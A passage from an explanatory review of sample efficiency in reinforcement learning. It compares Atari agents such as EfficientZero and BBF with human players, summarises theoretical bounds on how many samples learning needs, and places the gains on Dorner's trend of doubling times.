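| Data-Efficient Rainbow, the 2019 retuned version | One update per step | 0.183 |
| SPR | Predicting its own future states, augmented images, two updates per step | 0.337 |
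| SR-SPR | Periodic resets, which allow up to 16 updates per step | 0.631 |
| BBF | A much larger network, stronger resets, changing horizons, weight decay | 1.045 |

Each step from one agent to the next changes several things at once, so the differences between agents don't exactly measure the effect of any one change. But reusing data, which uses extra computation to reduce the amount of new data needed, clearly accounts for a large share of the gains. It explains most of SimPLe's early advantage over Rainbow and, combined with resets to prevent overfitting, much of the jump from SPR to SR-SPR.

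Increasing network size contributes about as much to BBF's performance, but only when combined with the changes that let a large network learn from little data. EfficientZero reached the same average score with a very small network, so a large network isn't necessary to reach that score.

Prediction as an extra learning signal has the strongest support because it matters in both kinds of agent. EfficientZero loses more than half of its mean score without it, and BBF also drops substantially. Agents probably learn too little from rewards alone in two hours of play, which is the reason Ye and colleagues gave for adding prediction. The gain comes from a better learning method, and prediction adds little computation compared with search.

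The evidence for planning is much weaker. EfficientZero's large leads over BBF in Asterix and Q\*bert may come from its search, but the two agents differ in too many other ways to be sure. BBF reaches a human-level average across the Atari games without planning, so planning isn't necessary for that. This result doesn't settle whether planning lets a small network match a large one, or whether adding search would improve BBF.

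## Comparisons with human players

EfficientZero and BBF both score about 1 on the human-normalised scale, so the importance of their results depends on whose play defines a score of 1. The reference comes from 2015, when DeepMind compared DQN with a professional games tester on 49 Atari games. According to *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017), the tester practised each game for two hours, and DeepMind then averaged the tester's scores over 20 more episodes. The reference is one person's average, so it doesn't show how much people differ.

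### The reference and the records

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) compared the usual human scores, which they credit to the DQN work, with world records from Twin Galaxies, a site that registers video-game scores. They found records for 58 of 61 games. On the human-normalised scale, the median record is 44 and the mean is 993. The median for the 26 Atari 100k games, calculated from their table, is also about 44.

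| Game | Human reference | World record | Record, human-normalised | EfficientZero, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 1,556,345 | 860 | 7.1 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 1,000,000 | 121 | 3.06 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 251,916 | 36 | 0.08 |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 864 | 30 | 14.3 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 999,999 | 24 | 0.02 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 101,800 | 1.5 | 0.001 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21 | 1.2 | 1.16 |

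A normalised score of 1 represents very different levels of skill in different games, and averages over games mix these levels together. In Private Eye, a score of 1 is about two-thirds of the way from random play to the record. In Demon Attack, it is about a thousandth of the way, so EfficientZero can score seven times the human reference and still be less than 1% of the way to the record.

Toromanoff and colleagues argue that claims of superhuman play on Atari are misleading because the usual human reference is a beginner's score. After 200 million frames of training, Rainbow's median is about 2 on the usual scale, where the reference human scores 1. Measured against human world records, its median is 4.2%, and it beats the record in only two games.

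World records are a poor measure of sample efficiency. Players set them in sessions of several hours, whereas researchers usually stop an agent's test game after 30 minutes, and in an easy game like Atlantis the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Records also don't show how long the players had practised. They do show how much skill there is to learn, and some agents have since reached them with far more data. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), an agent called GDI-H³ scored 999,999 points in Asterix after 200 million frames, and Agent57 beat the record in Alien after 100 billion, or about 53 years of continuous play. In Amidar, however, GDI-H³ got only 1% of the way to the record.

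### Fifteen minutes of practice

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues studied how fast ordinary people learn. They chose Frostbite and Venture, in which people outscored DDQN (Double DQN, an improved version of DQN), and Amidar and Star Gunner, in which DDQN outscored people. They recruited 127 people online, 71 for Frostbite and 18 or 19 for each other game. Each person played one unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes, knowing only that the arrow keys and the spacebar did something and that they should work out the rest.

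People did better than random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes, they had passed the scores DDQN reached after 10 million and 25 million frames (46 and 115 hours of play). In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score DDQN reached after 920 hours. In every game but Amidar, they reached the professional tester's score within 15 minutes.

This study is the source of the common claim that people learn in minutes what takes agents millions of frames. The claim is out of date for agents, because DDQN was not designed to save data and EfficientZero trains on 400,000 frames (100,000 environment steps). The result about the tester still matters, because fifteen minutes of play is only 13,500 steps. If people hired online can match the tester in that time, an agent that needs 100,000 steps to do so uses about seven times as much play.

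That factor of seven is uncertain. The learning curves show each person's best score so far, while the reference is an average over episodes, so the comparison overstates human performance. Only two of the four games, Frostbite and Amidar, are in Atari 100k, and Amidar is the one in which people had not caught up by the end of the 15 minutes.

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues then tested what helps people learn the game Frostbite. People averaged 356 points in their first episode of the ordinary version, 1,848 if they had first read the game's original manual, and 1,144 if they had first watched a capable player for 86 seconds. Without such help, people needed about five minutes of play to reach about 1,000 points. The manual gave readers no moves to copy, so their higher scores suggest that they used it to build a model of how the game works. The result also shows that people can learn a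 good deal about a game from information that a count of environment steps leaves out.

### Games with the familiar parts hidden

People playing a game for the first time already expect ladders to be for climbing and keys to open doors. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a small game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it to hide different kinds of information without changing the layout or the shortest solution. For each version they recruited 120 new players, told them nothing about the goal, and gave them up to 30 minutes.

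| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and spikes for the key | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
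| Textured empty space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain-block objects among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual knowledge about objects hidden | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

Knowing what a particular object is for mattered less than two general expectations: that objects that stand out from the background are worth investigating, and that similar-looking objects behave alike. Without any of these cues, people took 11 times as long and moved almost at random. Many also gave up, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

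Dubey and colleagues checked whether the altered games were simply harder to see by training an RL agent on a smaller version. The agent received a curiosity bonus because the game's only reward came at the end. Hiding the objects or their meaning did not significantly affect the agent. It took nearly twice as long to train when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. An agent with random weights therefore has some built-in assumptions, though far fewer than a person.

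People learned faster than this agent even without their visual knowledge. In a simple game, they made about 3,000 inputs in just under a minute, so the 20 minutes they took without that knowledge corresponds to about 60,000 inputs. The agent needed about 4 million on a similarly simple game. People may still have benefited from knowing how gravity and arrow keys work, since turning the game on its side or reversing the keys each raised their time from 1.8 to nearly three minutes. The agent also dates from 2017, and a more sample-efficient one might have closed much of the gap.

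The Frostbite experiments seem to suggest the opposite. When Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams, people averaged 417 points in their first episode, compared with 356 in the normal game. But the blurred screen still showed the water, ice floes and igloos clearly, and knowing about birds is little help in a game where they push the player around. The 95% confidence intervals were also wide, at 216 to 618 for the blurred game and 167 to 545 for the normal one, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Neither study gives much reason to think that people learn quickly mainly because they recognise particular objects.

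### EMPA, an agent with built-in theories

If people learn quickly because they start with general ideas about objects, an agent that starts with those ideas should learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. The world model of their agent, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), is a short program in a language for describing games, not a neural network. The program specifies how each class of object moves, what happens when two classes touch, and what wins or loses the game.

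EMPA doesn't have to learn to see. It receives a list of the objects, their positions and their collisions. From these it works out which program best explains the game, using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) · p(θ)

θ is a candidate program, s is the series of states EMPA has seen and a is the actions it took. With ten classes of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ candidates. All of them start out equally likely, so their ranking depends on how well each predicts what happened. Suppose EMPA touches a red block and loses. Programs in which red blocks are harmless then become very unlikely. Because the rules apply to whole classes, one collision is enough to learn about every red block. A deep network may need many collisions.

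To choose what to do, EMPA treats the most probable program as a simulator and searches through imagined futures. It scores each imagined state with

V = R_G + R_SG + R_GG

where the three terms reward reaching a goal, reaching a subgoal such as picking up a needed key, and getting closer to either. Some of the goals are experiments. EMPA plans routes whose only purpose is to bring together two kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch.

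Tsividis, Loula and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people playing each game. Each game had four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts. All objects were blocks of plain colour, and the colours changed from person to person, so neither people nor agents could guess an object's role from its looks. The measure of learning efficiency was

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

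A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps, about what DDQN did in the game Bait, scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, roughly 1,600 times lower.

EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people in 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people in about two-thirds of them. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow was no better on average. In one variant of a game called Zelda, the player must collect three keys before reaching the door. People and EMPA could win every level within 2,000 steps, while DDQN took 800,000 to reach the third level and never got past it.

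The size of these gaps is little evidence about EfficientZero or BBF, which did not yet exist. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, at which point DDQN and Rainbow were still exploring at random. EMPA also had advantages over people. The games waited for its next move but kept running while people thought. More importantly, the games were written in the same description language that EMPA uses for its models, so the correct model of each game was always among its candidates or close to one of them. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work on tasks that fit the language less closely.

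EMPA is still useful evidence about headroom in data because it shows that an agent can learn some new games in a few hundred steps if it starts with suitable knowledge. Learning a model wasn't enough by itself. Versions that kept the model but explored at random, or lacked parts of the planner, failed about as often as DDQN in many games. By contrast, BBF reaches the human average on Atari 100k without planning. Many of EMPA's games give no reward until the player has done several things in the right order, whereas Atari 100k mostly leaves such games out.

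But people wrote EMPA's knowledge by hand, so its results leave open whether a general learning method could acquire the same knowledge and how much data it would need.

### Is equal playing time a fair comparison?

Comparing people and agents after equal playing time arguably understates the agent's sample efficiency, because people don't start from scratch. A 20-year-old has spent roughly 100,000 waking hours learning to see, move and predict what other things will do, using a brain shaped by evolution. EfficientZero starts with random weights and has two hours to learn both to see and to play. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues call their own comparison of people with DDQN's early scores unfair because people arrive with a working visual system.

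This knowledge matters even in games with few recognisable objects. In River Raid, a player gets points immediately for shooting a fuel container but can fly longer by collecting it. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agents didn't learn to treat fuel as useful, so they died quickly. Prior knowledge can also mislead people. When Dubey and colleagues put a princess in plain view and hid rewards elsewhere, all 30 human players assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

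The agent's two hours don't include the play used to develop it. Researchers design and tune agents on the same games they report. BBF's ablations, for example, used 15 runs on each of 26 games, so testing a single variant took about 700 hours of play. None of that experience enters the final network's weights, but some of it affects the agent's design and settings. BBF's design still worked well on other Atari games. No one ran a comparable series of earlier attempts to choose the best way for the human tester to learn.

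The agent also gets far more training out of each moment of play, since EfficientZero and BBF reuse each transition more than 250 times. People learn while they play and presumably also go over the game in their heads, but nobody can count a person's learning updates, so people and agents can't be compared at an equal replay ratio.

Some common training set-ups also give the agent hints. Ending a training episode when the agent loses a life, as EfficientZero's training did, teaches it to avoid dying. Giving it a list of only the useful buttons means it doesn't have to try the others. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow without either hint and with sticky actions, and its median score, as a percentage of the world record, fell from 4.2% to 2.7%. They ran each game only once and used their own version of Rainbow, so chance or small differences in the code may explain some of the drop.

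The agent spends its two hours on one fixed game, whereas people playing EMPA's 90 games applied what they learned on one level to new layouts.

### What "human-level data efficiency" can mean

In the simplest sense, an agent has human-level sample efficiency if it gets the same score as the reference player after the same amount of play. The news site The Decoder described BBF as reaching human learning efficiency because the human testers also had two hours to practise. EfficientZero and BBF meet this standard on average across the 26 Atari games, but each falls short of the reference player in about half of them.

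A stricter standard is that the agent's score keeps up with people's throughout learning. People reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in three of four games, and in EMPA's games they needed only a few hundred actions. Neither EfficientZero nor BBF has shown human-level scores after so little play. The evidence so far suggests that they don't meet this standard, though Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues measured human learning curves for only two of the Atari 100k games.

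EfficientZero is clearly not human-level if the term means the skill of the best players. Its score in Asterix, one of its better games, is about 2.5% of the way from random play to the record. But it would be odd to expect any learner, human or not, to match a record after two hours of play.

Sample efficiency can also be measured by counting everything a learner has ever experienced. By this measure, an agent that goes from random weights to the human tester's level in two hours of play may already be more efficient than a person, who has a lifetime of experience before those two hours. But no one knows how to convert a childhood, let alone evolution, into environment steps. The closest test is Dubey and colleagues' fully disguised game, which prevents people from using some of their prior knowledge. Running EfficientZero or BBF on that game, with the same sparse reward, would show how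 much of the remaining human advantage comes from visual knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

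## Theory on whether a learned model saves data

How much a better learning method could gain without prior knowledge is partly a mathematical question. For simple enough problems, theorists can work out the minimum number of samples any possible learner needs, including learners nobody has built. These limits bear directly on headroom in data because they constrain the best possible method, which experiments can't observe.

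### Sample complexity in finite problems

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines *sample complexity* as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. A sample is one observed transition, and a learned policy's error is how far its value falls short of the best policy's.

The sharpest results are for problems with finite numbers of states S and actions A, where a learner can keep a separate table entry for every state-action pair. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor γ no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon. The learner must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best from every state. Theorists often let it draw samples from any state-action pair, which removes the problem of exploration.

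Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present the known lower bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, any method needs at least

SA / ( (1−γ)³ · ε² )

samples, or it will fail on some problem of that size. The requirement grows with SA because, in an arbitrary problem, the result of one action reveals nothing about any other. It grows with 1/ε² because averaging noisy outcomes takes four times as many samples to halve the error.

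In a game with 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, values go up to 10. If an error of 0.5 is acceptable, the bound is 400 × 1,000 / 0.25 = 1.6 million samples, or 4,000 for each state-action pair.

The simplest model-based method matches this bound. It records how often each next state followed each pair, then computes the best policy for the estimated game as if the estimate were exact. This can work even when the estimate is quite poor. For rough accuracy, the guarantee requires on the order of 1/(1−γ) samples per pair, which is 10 here, although each pair has 100 possible next states. Planning depends on the average value of what follows an action, which a few samples can estimate even when they are too few to estimate 100 separate probabilities.

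Standard Q-learning is the model-free counterpart. It makes the same kind of update as DQN, but to a table instead of a network, and it uses a new sample for each update.

| Method | Samples, ignoring constants and logarithms | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 1.6 million |
| Estimated model plus planning | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 1.6 million |
| Standard Q-learning, for ε up to 1 | SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 16 million |
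| Variance-reduced Q-learning, for ε up to 1 | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 1.6 million |

Theorists have found a problem with four states and two actions on which Q-learning can't avoid its extra factor of 1/(1−γ). One cause is that taking the maximum over noisy estimates tends to pick out overestimates. Variance reduction, a technique from optimisation that makes the updates less noisy, removes the factor without a learned model. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also give a model-free algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors once ε is small enough.

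Model-based and model-free methods still differ when data is limited. In the example, the result for variance-reduced Q-learning covers only errors of 1 or less, and reaching an error of 1 takes 400,000 samples. With 100,000 samples the bound allows an error of about 2, and only the model-based method has a guarantee that matches it. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods are optimal even with very little data, whether the learner samples freely, explores by playing or works from a fixed record. Many classical model-free methods are not optimal with so little data. It is an open question whether any model-free method can match model-based ones everywhere and still use less memory.

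Even good model-based methods used to have weak guarantees when the agent had to explore. UCBVI encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. Its guarantee becomes optimal only after about S³AH³ episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 4 billion episodes. Chi and colleagues describe a later method, MVP, which rebuilds its model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair reaches a power of two. Its guarantee is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of episodes. Some of this improvement may be in what theorists can prove rather than in how well the methods perform.

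These results don't translate directly into a comparison of EfficientZero with BBF. The Q-learning in the table uses each sample once, while the model-based method keeps them all. If a Q-learner stored its samples and replayed them with shrinking updates until its Q-table stopped changing, it would reach the best values for the estimated game, which are the values the planner computes. The gap in finite problems therefore comes from how thoroughly the learner uses its data. BBF replays its data heavily, so it is closer to the planner than to textbook Q-learning.

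### Linear control

The bound above is for a learner that knows nothing about how states relate to one another. Linear control is the classic case in which the learner knows something useful. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a machine's parts, and the action u is a list of d numbers, with d no larger than n:

x_(t+1) = A·x_t + B·u_t + random noise

Here A and B are unknown matrices. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares methods that estimate the dynamics with popular methods that don't.

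They began by estimating the value of a fixed controller. The model-based method estimates how each state leads to the next and solves for the value function. Least-squares temporal difference learning, a standard model-free method, fits the value function to the observed costs. On the family of problems they analysed, the model-based method's squared error after T steps is on the order of n²/T, which no method can improve on. The model-free method's squared error is at least on the order of n³/T, so it needs about n times as much data.

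A rough count suggests that this is because both methods must estimate on the order of n² unknown numbers, while each step supplies n numbers about the dynamics and only one about the cost. EfficientZero's consistency loss exploits the same imbalance.

For the task of finding the best controller, Tu and Recht chose a special case in which control is not penalized and can cancel the state at every step. Their model-free method, policy gradient, adjusts the controller directly according to how well each trial went. Its noise depends on the baseline, a reference value that it subtracts from the observed outcome. The last column of the table applies their formulas to n = 10, d = 5 and trials of T = 100 steps, ignoring constants.

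| Method | Error after N trials | Trials needed, relative to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate A and B, then plan | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, advantage baseline | at least nd²/N | 5 |
| Policy gradient, value baseline | at least Tn²d/N | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | at least T²n³d/N | 1,000,000 |

The advantage baseline measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. Tu and Recht supplied the exact advantage and value functions, which a real agent would have to estimate, so the comparison favors policy gradient. Still, a good baseline removes most of the gap. The results also hold only in the limit of many trials, for these model-free methods, and for a learner that knows the system is linear.

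### Dynamics with a compact description

*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proved a larger gap that holds for a whole class of model-free methods. It used *factored* problems, in which the state consists of several variables and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the others.

Twenty dials with four positions each have about 1.1 trillion joint settings, too many to learn a separate table entry for each. If each dial's next position depends only on one dial's current position, the action and the time step, then with two actions and 20 steps, 12,800 probabilities describe how all the dials move. Each step also gives evidence about all 20 dials, and that evidence applies even to joint settings the learner has never seen.

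For problems of this kind with H steps, Sun and colleagues give a model-based algorithm that needs an amount of data polynomial in H. They call an algorithm model-free if it can access states only through the outputs of a given set of value functions or policies. When that set is built from the best value functions for the candidate models, any model-free algorithm needs on the order of 2^H episodes. With far fewer, it has at least a one-in-three chance, on some problem, of ending more than 0.5 below the best policy, where total reward is at most 1.

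The exponential gap matters only for long problems. In this example, the guaranteed upper bound on the data the model-based algorithm needs grows roughly as H⁹, with a large multiplier. With two actions and an error of 0.5, this bound drops below 2^H only when H reaches about 75 steps. The algorithm may need much less data than the bound, however.

The assumptions are also strong. The true dynamics must be among the candidate models, and in the factored case the learner must know the reward function and which variables influence which. Sun and colleagues point out that a richer set of value functions can reveal the underlying state and avoid the lower bound. A large Q-network trained on raw screens may well do this, so the theorem is weak evidence against agents like BBF.

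Having the right model among the candidates isn't enough either. Sun and colleagues also construct problems on which every algorithm needs on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes. With two actions and 30 steps, A^(H−1) is 537 million. These problems resemble a combination lock, because only one sequence of moves earns the reward and wrong sequences reveal almost nothing about it. DreamerV3's score of zero on Deep Sea shows the same difficulty in practice.

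### Compounding model error

All of this assumes that the learner can fit its model well. If the model's predictions go wrong with probability ε_m per step, the imagined and real rollouts may have parted by step t with probability up to about t·ε_m. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, turned this into a guarantee:

real return ≥ imagined return − [ 2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π/(1−γ) ]

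Here r_max is the largest possible reward, and ε_π measures how far the policy has moved since it collected the model's training data. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and an unchanged policy, a model error of 0.1% gives a possible loss of 19.8, out of a maximum return of 100. At 1% the possible loss is 198, which exceeds the maximum return, so the guarantee is uninformative.

Janner and colleagues therefore considered *branched* rollouts, which start from a real stored state and run for only k steps in the model. Their first bound for these was best at k = 0, meaning that the agent shouldn't use the model at all. The reason is that the bound assumes the model gets worse as fast as the policy moves away from its data. When they measured this, the model's error did grow as the policy changed, but more slowly the more data the model had trained on. Replacing the pessimistic assumption with ε_m′,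 the model's error under the current policy, changes the bound to

real return ≥ branched return − 2·r_max · [ γ^(k+1)·ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ) + k·ε_m′/(1−γ) ]

Comparing k with k + 1 shows that one more imagined step improves the guarantee only while γ^k·ε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and a policy shift ε_π of 0.1, the guarantee improves for 69 imagined steps if the model error ε_m′ is 0.05, for 11 if it is 0.09, and for none if it is 0.1 or more. Imagined steps help most when the policy has moved far from the stored data and the model is still accurate. EfficientZero's fresh searches from old positions rely on the same condition.

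Janner and colleagues tested the idea in simulated robot control with an agent called MBPO. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC, a leading model-free agent at the time, did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping task, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still accurate enough at that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

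The MBPO paper also gave SAC as many updates per step as MBPO, without a model, and SAC learned only slightly faster. This looked like good evidence for the model in 2019, but BRO later did well on such tasks without one. SAC may therefore have gained little from the extra updates partly because of a training problem that a model happened to relieve.

Later agents limit the effects of compounding error with techniques such as DreamerV3's short rollouts and EfficientZero's value prefix, but Zidan and colleagues list it among the persistent challenges for world models in 2026.

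### What the bounds imply for headroom

For arbitrary finite problems, better algorithms could reduce the data needed by almost nothing. Existing methods already match the lower bound for all methods, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Even an ideal learner wouldn't save much, because 100,000 steps can't visit every state-action pair even once in a problem with more than 100,000 pairs.

The bounds are worse for problems with continuous states. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) shows that, without further assumptions about structure, the number of samples needed to learn the best value function grows at least as fast as 1/ε^(2+d), where ε is the error and d is the number of state dimensions. For an error of 0.1, that is 10,000 samples in two dimensions and a trillion in ten, even when the environment is deterministic.

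EfficientZero and BBF learn from screens with tens of thousands of pixels in 100,000 steps, so the games must have a great deal of structure that their networks can use. Large savings in data have to come from structure in the environment that the learner either assumes, such as linear dynamics or independent dials, or has already learned, as people have with objects and goals.

Some kinds of structure reduce the data needed by a limited amount. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) covers environments where the starting state soon stops mattering. The number of steps this takes, called the mixing time, replaces one factor of the effective horizon in the bound. With γ = 0.99 and a mixing time of 5 steps, the learner needs about a twentieth of the data.

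*Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022) studies a setting closer to learning from a screen. Many observations correspond to the same hidden state, and the agent has to work out which belong together. The lower bound has one part for learning that grouping and another for learning a good policy once the grouping is known. An agent that already knows the grouping from earlier tasks needs data only to learn the policy. This saves steps on the new task, but learning the grouping used data from the earlier tasks, so total data use falls only if the grouping is useful for many tasks.

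It is unclear how much of this carries over to deep networks. The bounds concern the worst problem in a class, and Asterix may be far easier than the worst game of its size. Sun and colleagues' theorem requires that some setting of the network match the true dynamics of Asterix, which nobody can check. The theorems also leave out the training problems that BBF's resets address, and most of them don't count computation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their general algorithm has no obvious efficient implementation, so a proof that a method needs little data may not show that it is practical to run.

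## Measurements of the gain, its cost in computation and its trend

Theory does not establish how much data agents such as EfficientZero have saved. Published estimates of the reduction range from less than fourfold to 500-fold, mostly because researchers compare their agents with different baselines.

### The gain against different baselines

Ye and colleagues report the largest gain in sample efficiency. EfficientZero trained on 400,000 frames per game and DQN on 200 million, 500 times as many, yet their scores on the 26 Atari 100k games are close. DQN has the higher mean human-normalised score (2.20 to 1.943), and EfficientZero has the higher median (1.090 to 0.959).

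DQN is a weak baseline for data efficiency. Its developers weren't trying to save frames, and it probably trained for much longer than it needed to reach its final score. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF, after two hours of play, roughly matches DQN both after 256 hours and after 500 times as much data, which is about 925 hours. Both can be true if DQN's score barely rose between 256 and 925 hours. In that case, the saving is 500-fold measured from the end of DQN's training but only about 130-fold measured from the point where its score levelled off.

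The factor is smaller still against a stronger baseline. Schwarzer and colleagues also counted the samples each agent needed to reach an interquartile mean of 1, the human reference. BBF needed a fifth as many as SR-SPR, the agent it builds on, and at most a sixteenth as many as DQN and two of its descendants, Rainbow and IQN.

The most informative baseline for EfficientZero is MuZero Reanalyze, which Ye and colleagues ran with the same settings. In 100,000 steps, Reanalyze reached a mean human-normalized score of 0.562, compared with 1.943 for EfficientZero. Converting this gap in score into a saving in samples requires knowing how long Reanalyze would take to reach 1.943. One commentator guessed by assuming that the score rises linearly with play. EfficientZero was at about 190% of the human score and Reanalyze at about 50%, so Reanalyze would need 3.8 times as much data. The same calculation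 gives 3.5 with the exact means and 4.8 with the medians.

The factor of 3.8 assumes a straight line, because nobody ran Reanalyze until it caught up. Learning curves often flatten, as those of SPR and SR-SPR did when Schwarzer and colleagues trained them for a million steps, ten times the usual budget. If Reanalyze slowed down too, it would need more than 3.8 times the data, and if it stopped improving below 1.943, it would never catch up. The published Reanalyze agent kept improving, to a mean of 21.7, but its score was only about 39 times as high with 500 times the data. A power law through those two points gives a factor of about eight. This estimate is also rough, because the published agent had a larger network and its mean covers 57 games. If the curve instead started slowly and then sped up, the factor would be below 3.8.

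| Agent | Baseline | Score at which the two are compared | Saving in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | DQN | DQN's final mean and median, 26 games | about 500 |
| BBF | DQN | DQN's score after 256 hours, 55 games | about 130 |
| BBF with two updates per step | Rainbow | Rainbow's score after 20 million steps, 55 games | about 20 |
| BBF | DQN, Rainbow and IQN | Human-level interquartile mean, 26 games | at least 16 |
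| BBF | SR-SPR | Human-level interquartile mean, 26 games | 5 |
| EfficientZero | MuZero Reanalyze | EfficientZero's mean, 26 games | 3.8, a guess |

The factor of 500 covers everything that changed between DQN and EfficientZero, including the greater reuse of data that DQN could have adopted without any new idea. The factor of 3.8 is an estimate of what EfficientZero's changes added to an agent that already reused its data heavily. That is a large gain for a single paper, but much weaker evidence of headroom than a factor of 500 would be.

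### Dorner's study of the trend

A series of results over several years is less sensitive to the choice of one baseline. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) assembles such a series from published work. It defines an algorithm's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples the algorithm needs to reach a fixed score on a given task. Halving the samples needed for a fixed score is easier to interpret than doubling a game score, which may not mean doubling the skill.

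Dorner read the sample counts off training curves in published papers rather than running any agents. The Atari series covers 13 agents, from DQN to LASER, and uses their median human-normalised score over 57 games. In the other two series, agents learn to make simulated bodies walk, run or handle objects, using exact measurements such as joint positions in one series and only images in the other.

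For the date of each paper, Dorner recorded the smallest number of samples that any agent had needed up to then, and fitted an exponential curve to these records:

S(t) = S₀ · 2^(−t/T)

T is the doubling time of sample efficiency, or how long it takes for the number of samples needed to halve. Papers that set no new record also count as data points, so long periods without progress make T longer.

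| Tasks | Score to reach | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | Median of DQN | 11 months |
| Atari, 57 games | Median of Double DQN | 10 months |
| Atari, 57 games | Median of Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| Atari, 57 games | Median of C51 | 18 months |
| Simulated control from measurements | Various | 5 to 24 months, average 11 |
| Simulated control from images | Various | 4 to 9 months, average 5 |

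The figures for control from images are the least reliable, because that benchmark dates only from 2018. Dorner points out that the curve fitted to one of its walking tasks implies that agents will learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible. Sample efficiency on Atari barely improved in 2016, then rose quickly after researchers began training agents to predict the whole distribution of returns.

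The main caveat is that researchers judged the early agents by their final scores and could easily generate more simulated play, so they had little reason to tune the agents to learn from fewer frames. If later researchers did, the trend partly measures a change in researchers' goals. Dorner's example is Rainbow, whose sample efficiency on the smaller set of Atari games rose more than tenfold when researchers retuned it, mainly by updating the network more often. At a doubling time of 11 months, a tenfold gain equals about three years of progress. Dorner replies that if this effect were large, the early agents would use many more samples than the fitted curve implies, and they mostly don't.

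The study also leaves out the samples that researchers use while developing an agent, and there can be many of them. For example, developers kept changing the network of OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, during its original training. Retraining the agent with the final design took less than a third as long.

Better sample efficiency was only part of the progress on Atari from 2015 to 2020. Over that period, the most ambitious projects increased their training from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or from 38.6 days of play (misprinted as hours in Dorner's paper) to 47.6 years. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, and about every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation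 together.

### EfficientZero and BBF on the trend line

DQN's *Nature* paper appeared in February 2015 and EfficientZero in late 2021, about 81 months later. At a doubling time of 11 months, matching DQN should by then have taken about 165 times fewer samples. EfficientZero took 500 times fewer, about three times the predicted reduction, which corresponds to a doubling time of nine months and puts it about a year and a half ahead of the trend. This gap is noticeable but does not show a break in the trend, because Dorner's own estimates of the doubling time for Atari range from 10 to 18 months.

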